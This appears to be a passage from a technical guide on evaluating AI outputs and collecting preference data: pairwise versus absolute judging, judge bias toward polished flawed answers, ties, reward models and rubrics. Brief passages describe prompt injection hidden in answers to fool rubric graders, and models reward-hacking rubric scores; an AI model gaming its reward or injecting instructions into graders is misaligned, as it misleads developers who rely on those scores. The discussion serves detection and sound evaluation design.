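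Even the 55% is uncertain. The researchers counted three runs on each of 288 pairs as 864 comparisons. If the runs on each pair mostly agreed, the margin of error is nearly 6 points, and the result could be due to chance. The experiment mainly shows that this model could not score creative writing and could barely compare two pieces of it.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work for 30 legal tasks from prompts designed to give three levels of quality, so the correct order did not come from either judging format. Practising attorneys then compared the outputs and scored them with detailed rubrics. The comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while the rubric scores had only 0.15 and took more than twice as long. Model judges showed the same pattern. The difference was smaller for single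 judgments, with the better output winning 66.9% of the time under comparison and 54.2% under scoring. These particular rubrics may also explain some of scoring's poor result, since *SoK* cites work on American exams in which a pairwise judge who had the rubric did no better than ordinary rubric scoring.

### Where comparison was easier to mislead

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether tone could distract a model from its assigned criterion. They first gave four open models answers that all followed three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and told the models to judge only whether the answers followed those instructions. When scoring answers one at a time, the models gave equally good answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. When comparing them in pairs, the models declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time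 and tended to favour answers rewritten to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering.

In a second experiment, the researchers recorded which of two chatbot answers each model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer in one of these styles without changing its content. The preference flipped about 35% of the time when the models compared the answers and 9% when they scored them. The flip rate measures consistency with the model's earlier verdict, not accuracy. The scale may explain part of the difference, because a rewrite that raises the losing answer's score from 5 to 6, where it ties with the other answer, doesn't count as a flip.

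The most useful test had a definite answer key, because software could verify whether each answer followed three formatting instructions. The researchers tested answers that followed all three against answers that broke one, two or three. Comparison and scoring both usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several instructions. But when the researchers made the faulty answers more assertive, comparison became much less accurate for answers with one or two violations, while scoring accuracy hardly changed.

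Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better format depended on the kind of pair. They used ordinary chatbot answers and a set of deceptive pairs, in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks better but does not. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label:

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Deceptive pairs, scoring | Deceptive pairs, comparing |
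|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

Ties may exaggerate pairwise comparison's lead over absolute scoring on the ordinary pairs, because the researchers used the models' scores directly there but used probability-weighted scores for the deceptive pairs. On the deceptive pairs, scoring's lead shrank to two points with GPT-4o, the best of the four judges. All four are far behind current models, so the size of the effect with today's models is uncertain.

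The models often noticed the problem and chose the wrong answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues asked the models to give reasons before their verdicts, then read the explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge had accurately described the weakness of the answer it then chose. In the earlier model of missed flaws, a judge that notices a flaw always chooses the sound answer, so that model is too optimistic for judges like these.

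Jeong and colleagues then had the judge write notes on each answer without seeing the other, and compare the answers using both sets of notes. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68% to 78%, the same accuracy it had with scoring, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pairs from 67% to 64%. When the judge was asked to reason about both answers at once, its accuracy on deceptive pairs fell to 63%, so the separation seems to have mattered more than the reasoning.

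Scoring is safer than comparison against only some kinds of manipulation. *SoK* reports that comparison resisted phrases designed to raise any answer's mark better than scoring did, and that attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time against rubric-based graders.

### How both sets of results can hold

Comparison can reduce a model's random error while giving more weight to its preference for polish. Suppose a sound answer is truly 1 point better than a flawed one. If the model scores them separately, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 2 points, and extra polish is worth 0.2 points. If it compares them, the noise falls to 1 point, but polish is now worth 0.8 points because the difference in tone stands out. With these invented numbers, the model chooses the sound answer this often:

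| Pair | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Equally polished answers | 69% | 84% |
| Flawed answer is more polished | 66% | 58% |

Because comparison is less noisy, it can be less accurate than scoring even when polish counts equally in both formats. If polish adds 1.5 points to the flawed answer, more than the true gap, scoring picks the sound answer 40% of the time and comparison only 31%. But lower noise cannot fully explain Tripathi and colleagues' results. The assertive rewrites hardly affected the accuracy of scores, so tone must have carried more weight in the comparisons.

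In the table's example, comparison makes fewer mistakes overall than scoring as long as fewer than about two thirds of the pairs are deceptive. A developer might still prefer scores, because random errors largely cancel over a large dataset while errors that favour polish add up.

Pairwise comparison also has trouble with rare, serious failures when the aim is to rank whole systems. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) added long random strings to 5% of the outputs from text-generation systems. The altered systems fell close to the bottom on two measures of distance from the correct text, but their Bradley–Terry rankings, which are based on pairwise comparisons, hardly changed. A pairwise choice records only which output is better, not by how much, so a system that fails completely on 5% of requests and wins 55% of its other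 comparisons still wins 52% overall.

### Model judges of student essays

Shibata and Miyamura tested both formats on two collections of student essays with human marks. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement with those marks. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones. On one collection, GPT-4o reached 0.51 when it scored essays directly and 0.65 when the researchers built a scale from its comparisons. Agreement also rose for the other four models.

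Some of this gain probably has little to do with the models' judgment. The comparison scale drew on 5,000 pairs, while direct scoring gave each essay a single score. Benton and Gallacher found that the number of judgments accounted for most of comparison's apparent advantage among human examiners. The researchers also stretched the comparison scale to cover the full range of marks, which would correct a model that marked too harshly or bunched its scores together. That correction raises kappa even if the order of the essays stays the same.

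Schools already use model judges. According to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, the company first asked models to mark essays with a rubric, but the models made large and inexplicable errors. It then switched to comparisons. The models now agree with human judges about 80% of the time, while human judges agree with each other about 85% of the time. The company attributes every large disagreement so far to human error, usually a reaction to handwriting. These are the company's own figures for a product it sells.

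No More Marking recommends a hybrid in which models make 90% of the judgments. Its *Greater power together* explains that people see each essay twice and models see it 18 times. For a school with 100 essays, people make 100 of the 1,000 comparisons. If they agree with the models 80% of the time, 100 comparisons estimate that rate to within about 8 percentage points. This is enough to reveal a serious failure, but not to detect a modest bias or check any one student's result. Because the models make most of the judgments, any preference they share will dominate the scale. The company reports in *The black box of AI assessment* that its AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do, which makes the scale more reliable but not necessarily more valid.

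Another kind of hybrid leaves all the comparisons to people. A model predicts each essay's quality from its text, and the Bradley–Terry analysis starts from that prediction and revises it using the human judgments. *Opportunities of natural language processing for comparative judgment assessment of essays* (De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simulation, this cut the number of judgments needed for a reliability of 0.70 by 15% to 41%. The model has less influence here than in the 90% hybrid, and its influence shrinks as people make more judgments.

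A detailed checklist can also outperform direct comparison. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to judge pairs of written feedback on student essays. When GPT-5.5 compared the feedback directly, it agreed with the experts on 107 of 136 pairs. When it answered yes-or-no questions written for each essay and added up the results, it agreed on 125. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since both methods used the same model and pairs. The pairs were matched for length, so a preference for longer feedback cannot explain it either.

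### Matching the format to the error

For near-ties, it is usually best to show the model both answers, in both orders, and ask for a score for each as well as a preference, with ties allowed. If the preference reverses when the order changes, it should count as a tie. To validate this method, the developer needs pairs of answers similar in quality and polish, each judged by several experts. The developer can then measure how often the model picks the same answer as the experts when most of them agree. When the experts are split, the model should often report a tie. As in the tests of examiners, errors in the reference labels will make the judge look less accurate than it is. The experts should not all judge in the format under test, or they may favour it, as the native speakers in *MENLO* may have done.

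When flaws have been planted, the model should first list the faults in each answer without seeing the other, then score each answer, and only then compare them. To validate this method, the developer can reuse the matched flawed and repaired versions of B and add a flawed version without the friendly comments. If the model's accuracy on the flawed function improves when the comments are removed, the comments were misleading it. Experts should also check the model's list of faults to establish whether it missed the flaw or found it and ignored it. If the model missed the flaw, more instructions may help. If it ignored the flaw, the developer may need to add a rule that any confirmed serious error outweighs presentation.

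Checkable facts don't need a comparison. The developer can break each answer into claims and have the model mark each one true or false, using a trusted reference or running code. For the date functions, one question would be whether February 2100 has 28 days. The method also works when both answers are wrong. Experts should label a sample of claims from good and bad answers, and the developer should report both the share of false claims that the model caught and the share of true claims that it rejected. A single accuracy figure can hide a useless judge, because if 95% of claims are true, a model that accepts every claim will be right 95% of the time.

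As with human judges, about 100 independent cases of each kind are enough for a rough estimate. The developer should test both formats on the same cases, since accuracy on near-ties is weak evidence of accuracy on hidden flaws. The results may not hold for another model or prompt. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. Han and Zheng (2026), in *AI and human scoring for postgraduate writing*, found mild fluctuations in AI scores over time, so a developer should rerun some of the expert-labelled cases at regular intervals.

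## Recording the judgments and training on them

After people or models judge the answers, the developer has to decide what to record, because a reward model can learn only from that record. If the developer records only which answer won, the record is the same whether the losing answer had clumsy variable names or a serious bug.

### From votes to rewards

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, gives the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

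loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13.

When judges disagree, their votes pull the scores in opposite directions. If a share p of the votes goes to answer A, the average loss is smallest when σ(rA − rB) equals p, which means that:

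rA − rB = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 55:45 split in favour of A therefore produces a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, which is about right for a near-tie. In the earlier example where one judge in ten notices the leap-year error, the split is 46:54, and the gap is about 0.16 in favour of the flawed answer.

Further training can turn this small gap into a large change in behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a gap in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by exp(gap/s), where s is a setting that keeps the new model close to the old one. With s at 0.1, a common value, a gap of 0.16 multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by about five, so a model that wrote it half the time before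 training would write it about 83% of the time afterwards.

Meta also generated many answers to each request and trained on the one with the highest reward. With that method, any gap in reward is enough for the flawed version to be chosen if everything else is equal. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends mainly on how accurate the rewards are among the best answers. Polished answers with hidden flaws are likely to be in that group.

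### Forced choices and ties

Many developers make judges pick a winner. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, left out a tie option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. When judges can't declare a tie, many labels for near-ties are close to random. Each pair usually has only one recorded winner, so the reward model can learn that the preference was weak only from other, similar pairs. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, reports that the standard loss often produces sizeable score gaps between tied videos.

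The standard loss has no place for ties, so developers who collect them often discard them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes older extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that give ties a probability of their own. In one, by Rao and Kupper, the probability that A wins is:

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + ν exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula for the probability that B wins is the same with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When ν is 1, there are no ties and the formula is the ordinary one. When ν is 3, two equal answers tie half the time, and an answer that is 2 logits better wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. Training on a recorded tie pulls the two scores together.

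Training on a tie pushes both answers towards the same reward. That is right when they are nearly equal in quality, but judges also call a tie when both answers are bad or when they can't tell which is better. The developer should give judges a separate option for each case. If a judge misses the leap-year error and declares a tie, training will push the sound and flawed functions towards the same reward, which is wrong but less harmful than a vote for the flawed function.

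Developers can also reduce polish bias by deliberately creating ties. Moya and colleagues explain that a model can come to rely on a surface feature either because the feature predicts the winner directly or because it tends to accompany real quality. More data of the same kind removes neither cause, so they add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in surface features and randomly label one answer in each pair the winner.

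A model learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent between the two options. In one test, a small language model recommended hotels. Quality depended on price, distance and star rating, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, were positively correlated with quality in the training data and negatively correlated with it in the test. When the training included 500 randomly chosen ties, the model was right 74.6% of the time. When it included the 500 ties on which the original model had the strongest unjustified preference, the model was right 92.1% of the time.

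For the date functions, a suitable tie would be the repaired version of B with and without its friendly explanation. The developer has to be sure that the explanation adds no value, because users may find some comments useful. Moya and colleagues tested only tasks in which they controlled the surface features, and leave open how to build reliable ties from ordinary data.

Software can also estimate which pairs are ties. *PLC-DPO* (2026) avoids pushing the model toward either output when the signal for a pair is weak. When 30% of the pairs in a dataset were replaced with exact ties, the method scored 68.5, compared with 51.6 for a rival. It was worse at recognising human disagreement. Its average estimated probability of a tie rose only from 0.081 when annotators were unanimous to 0.100 when most of them had called a tie.

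### When neither answer is acceptable

Meta's safety annotators chose between two answers and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. In 35% of the pairs, both answers were unsafe. Without the labels, the records for those pairs would have shown which answer the annotator chose, but not that it was unsafe.

Wang and colleagues let annotators mark "neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, then left those judgments out of training. This avoids rewarding the less bad answer, but it also discards the evidence that the model fails on that request. The standard loss can't use that evidence directly, because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

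An expert can solve this problem by repairing one of the answers. If both date functions treat every fourth year as a leap year, the expert can correct one and record two new pairs, in which the corrected function beats each original. The answers in each new pair differ in the calendar rule, so the reward model can learn it. The expert should change as little as possible, or the model may learn to reward something else about the repair.

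### Recording how much better

Meta's annotators also said how much better their chosen answer was. The report gives the share of test pairs on which its reward models agreed with the annotator:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
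| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern comes from the near-ties themselves. Annotators also agreed with each other less on similar answers, so even a perfect reward model would have scored badly in the fourth row. The average score therefore depends heavily on how many near-ties the test contains.

Developers have used ratings of preference strength in two main ways. Meta subtracted a margin, m, inside the loss, −log σ(gap − m), so that the model had to score clearly different answers further apart. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the whole loss by the strength, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs with known winners, their version scored 92.7 and both the margin version and the plain loss scored 91.5, a difference small enough to be only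 suggestive.

Multiplying votes by strength can also correct the result for the date functions. Suppose that, out of 100 judges, the 10 who notice the bug say A is much better (a strength of 3), and the other 90 express only slight preferences (a strength of 1), 36 for A and 54 for B. The weighted votes are 10 × 3 + 36 = 66 for A and 54 for B, or 55% for A. The learned gap changes from 0.16 in favour of the flawed function to 0.20 in favour of the sound one. This works only if the judges who missed the bug are less emphatic. If they all said "better" (a strength of 2), B would still win by 108 to 102.

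Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They prove that no method that learns only from choices can always find the model a developer would prefer. For example, one model might correct a dangerous medical error in one answer, while another improves the style of two others. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, but if the correction is worth 100 and each style improvement 0.2, the first is far better. People would make the same choices if the style improvements were worth more, so the size of the differences can't be calculated from the choices alone.

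Their annotators reported that naming a price made each judgment roughly 6–10% slower. In one experiment, people priced the differences between two models' answers to three requests, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on prices selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In a full training run, prices gave slightly better results than choices on pairs that differed in substance (47.2% against 44.8%) and worse results on matters of style (55.6% against 66.7%).

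The judges didn't pay the prices they stated, and stated prices can be careless. But the loss in this method is the squared difference between the reward gap and the price, so the model learns the average price. As with averaged scores, a few judges who object strongly to a flaw can outweigh the majority.

### Scores and reasons alongside the choice

Scores and choices often seem to contradict each other because one gives a tie where the other gives a winner. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The ratings and choices matched in only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Most mismatches were between a tie and a winner, and the two methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs.

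Much of the disagreement between scores and choices would probably have occurred even if the format had stayed the same. When people all made the same kind of choice, a fourth person agreed with the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even counting it as half an agreement when only one side called a tie. The answers on which scores and choices disagreed were also closer in quality. The disagreement is therefore better evidence that near-ties are common than that scores and choices measure different things.

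The format did affect how good a trained system looked. Bansal and colleagues built one reward model from ratings and another from choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with a reference answer, the system based on choices won 45.1% of the time and the one based on ratings won 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the two systems did about equally well. Developers should therefore also test a system in a format other than the one that produced its training data.

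Wang and colleagues' annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 before choosing between them. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the strength of preference at 0.90, perhaps partly because people tried to be consistent with their scores. When two answers had the same score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the choice added information.

Training on both records gave the best results. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scores reached 93.0 on RewardBench. Further training on the choices, weighted by strength, raised its score to 93.7, and a final adjustment raised it to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models in October 2024. These gains are also small, but scoring adds little work once a judge has read both answers.

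Written reasons did not help in the same way. A model trained to write out an annotator's reason before naming the winner scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. Reasons are still worth collecting for the developer to read. A short note such as "wrong for February 2100" shows that the only annotator who voted for A had found an error and was not being careless.

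### Disagreement that comes from taste

Reasons also help to separate missed flaws from differences in taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators preferred different answers, and not just slightly, in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded their causes, sometimes several for one pair:

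| Cause of disagreement | First dataset (MultiPref) | Second dataset (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of these people were not making mistakes. Someone who wants a short answer and someone who wants a long one can both be right, and a majority vote imposes one taste on everybody. Reward model scores don't show this conflict clearly. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on average scores put two answers nearly as far apart when annotators had strong opposite preferences (1.34 points) as when they agreed (1.57 points).

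They suggest giving each answer a range of possible rewards, which was better at identifying pairs that divided the judges. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a similar approach and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of it. If an answer has a bug that few judges notice, its range might include a small cluster of very low rewards. A developer should investigate that cluster before attributing it to minority taste, since errors caused some of the disagreements in both datasets.

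### Dropping near-ties

Developers often remove close or disputed pairs before training, and there is good evidence that this can help. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that training on overly difficult pairs lowered a model's win rate by 9.4%. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) improved results on almost all benchmarks by removing pairs that a separate reward model ranked differently from the label.

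Neither result shows that the removed pairs were harmless near-ties. A reward model that gives commented code higher scores will rank the well-commented date function first, and the filter will then remove the label of an expert who voted against it.

Keeping only unanimous pairs can be worse, because it removes noise but strengthens the bias towards the flawed answer. If three judges each independently choose the flawed answer 54% of the time, all three choose it 15.7% of the time and all three choose the sound one 9.7% of the time. The flawed answer therefore wins 62% of the unanimous pairs, and the log-odds in its favour triple from 0.16 to 0.48.

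Wang and colleagues' cleaning procedure has a similar weakness. To limit the effect of outliers, they kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair, and they dropped pairs on which even these three were far apart. They also dropped the 22% of pairs with an average preference near zero. Suppose three annotators slightly prefer B, but a fourth finds a bug in B and rates A much better. The procedure drops the fourth rating, and the pair enters the training set as a win for B. The cleaning raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but removing dissenting ratings raises agreement whether or not the labels improve.

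Pang, Zhu and colleagues (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, 2026) tried to use near-ties instead of dropping them. They applied DPO to pairs with a clear difference in score. For the rest, they trained the model to imitate the preferred answer, which avoids forcing the model to separate two similar answers. With one model, this raised the win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% on a benchmark that corrects for length, but lowered it from 20.4% to 16.6% on another. Imitation is reasonable if both answers are sound, but if the preferred answer is the polished function with the leap-year error, the model learns to copy the error.

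It is therefore safer to check a close pair for flaws before deciding what to do with it. If tests and a careful reader find none, the developer can drop the pair, give it a low weight or record a tie. If they find a flaw, the pair may be one of the most valuable in the set.

### Rewards from rubrics

A developer can also skip preferences and reward each answer for meeting written criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each request, with weights such as 1.0 for an essential point and 0.3 for an optional one. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

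A rubric for the date functions might have two essential criteria, correct counts for ordinary dates and correct handling of century years, each with weight 1. It might also have two optional criteria, comments and worked examples, with a combined weight of 0.6. A meets only the essential criteria and scores 2.0/2.6, or 0.77. B meets everything except the century-year criterion and scores 1.6/2.6, or 0.62. If the rubric's writer forgets to include century years, A scores 0.63 and B scores 1.

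Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical questions with several kinds of reward and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model trained on a direct score from 1 to 10 got 23.9%. Rubrics written for each request raised this to 32.0%, or to 35.9% when the model writing them had a reference answer. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria did worse than rubrics for each request because it missed the errors typical of particular questions. HealthBench may favour training on rubrics because it also grades with them.

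*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training a model on rubric scores could raise those scores while reducing qualities the rubric didn't list, such as factual precision and conciseness. Using a stronger model to check the criteria roughly halved the loss of quality but could not prevent it, because the rubric still omitted those qualities.

Rubrics and comparisons can be combined. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model first lists the differences between two answers, then writes criteria to fit them and compares the answers on each criterion. Software adds a fixed bonus to an answer's score for every objective check it passes and subtracts the same amount for every check it fails. For example, answer A might have a comparison score of 0.2 and answer B a score of 0.6, with each check worth 0.5. If A passes a test of February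 2100 and B fails it, A's total is 0.7 and B's is 0.1.

Across four benchmarks, the comparative version agreed with the correct label 89.4% of the time on average, compared with 86.1% for a version that scored answers one at a time. Training with the comparative version as the reward led to an average result of 71.3, compared with 69.4 for the other version. This suggests using comparison for qualities that are a matter of degree, and absolute checks for errors that polish should not excuse.

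### A plan for 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of answers to programming questions and 250 hours of expert time. At five minutes per judgment, that is enough for three plain votes on every pair. The figures below are invented, but the calculations use the formulas from earlier sections. In 400 pairs, one answer is visibly better, by 3 logits. Another 300 pairs are near-ties, with a gap of 0.2 logits. In 200 pairs, one answer has a hidden flaw, and in the remaining 100, both answers have the same hidden flaw. The developer doesn't know which pairs belong to which group.

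The plan begins with a pilot, for which a specialist spends 12 hours preparing 24 realistic flaws. Experts then judge 96 pairs with planted flaws unaided, which takes 8 hours. They judge another 96 with test results and a model's critique to help them, which takes 13 hours at eight minutes each. They notice 10% of the flaws without the aids and 60% with them.

One expert then looks at each of the 1,000 pairs with the aids, which takes 133 hours. The expert runs any input that is supposed to make the code fail, passes or fails each answer, chooses one, rates the strength of the preference and writes a one-line reason. This first look sorts the pairs as far as possible:

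| What the first expert finds | Question and label | Aid | Number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw, clear preference | Choice with strength | Tests and critique | 1 |
| No flaw, slight preference (near-tie) | Choice with low weight, or a tie | Tests and critique | 1 |
| Flaw in one answer | Pass or fail for each, then a choice | An input that makes the code fail | 2 |
| Flaw in both answers | "Both unacceptable", then a repair | The same input, plus a reference answer | 2 |

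The experts should confirm about 120 flaws that appear in only one answer of a pair and 60 that appear in both. A second expert checks these 180 cases in 9 hours, and repairing one answer in each of the 60 shared cases takes another 20 hours. The developer spends 45 hours on a slow review of 60 random pairs in which nobody found a flaw, and keeps the last 10 hours for disputes.

To estimate accuracy, we assume that experts who miss a flaw in one answer still choose the sound answer 40% of the time, and that running the code prevents false alarms. When both answers share a flaw, we count a label as correct only if it records that both fail.

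| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Correct labels, three plain votes | Correct labels, plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible difference | 400 | 397 | 381 |
| Near-tie | 300 | 172 | 165 |
| Hidden flaw in one answer | 200 | 88 | 152 |
| Same flaw in both | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 657 | 758 |

The plan does slightly worse on the pairs without flaws, because most of them get one judgment instead of three. It does much better on pairs with a flaw in one answer, where its labels would produce a gap of about 1.15 in favour of the sound answer, while the majority labels from plain voting would produce a gap of about 0.24 in favour of the flawed one.

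The advantage depends on the pilot's results. If the aids raised the detection rate only to 14%, the two methods would produce about the same number of correct labels. If flaws were a tenth as common, plain voting would produce more correct labels (about 798 versus 778), though its mistakes would still be more harmful.

The slow review checks whether the pilot was realistic. After the first look, about 120 flawed pairs should remain among the 820 with no confirmed flaw, so a review of 60 of those 820 should find about nine. If it finds 20, the planted flaws were probably easier to notice than the real ones, and the developer should improve the tests before training on the labels.

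### Signs of failure

High agreement with a low detection rate is the most serious warning sign. The developer should measure agreement before removing outliers and report it next to the detection rate for each type of flaw.

The developer can easily measure a preference for length by taking pairs in which both answers pass the same tests and counting how often the longer one wins. If judges had no preference, the figure for 200 pairs would usually fall between 43% and 57%. If the longer answer wins 65% of the time, judges may value the extra detail or simply be impressed by it. The developer can test which explanation is right with pairs that differ only in padding, then use those pairs as ties in training if the padding proves worthless. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, so this bias is not inevitable.

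Scores that bunch at the top of the scale leave little room to record differences. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of the ratings were above the midpoint, and converting ratings into preferences produced ties in 40.8% of pairs. High scores may be deserved, so the developer should check the scores of answers with planted flaws. If these also get mostly fives, the scale needs clearer descriptions or benchmark answers.

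Some failures appear only after training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the judge that supplied the rewards and a stronger judge from a different model family. It tracked the gap between their scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is learning to score well with the training judge without giving better answers, and the developer should stop training and examine the answers on which the judges disagree.
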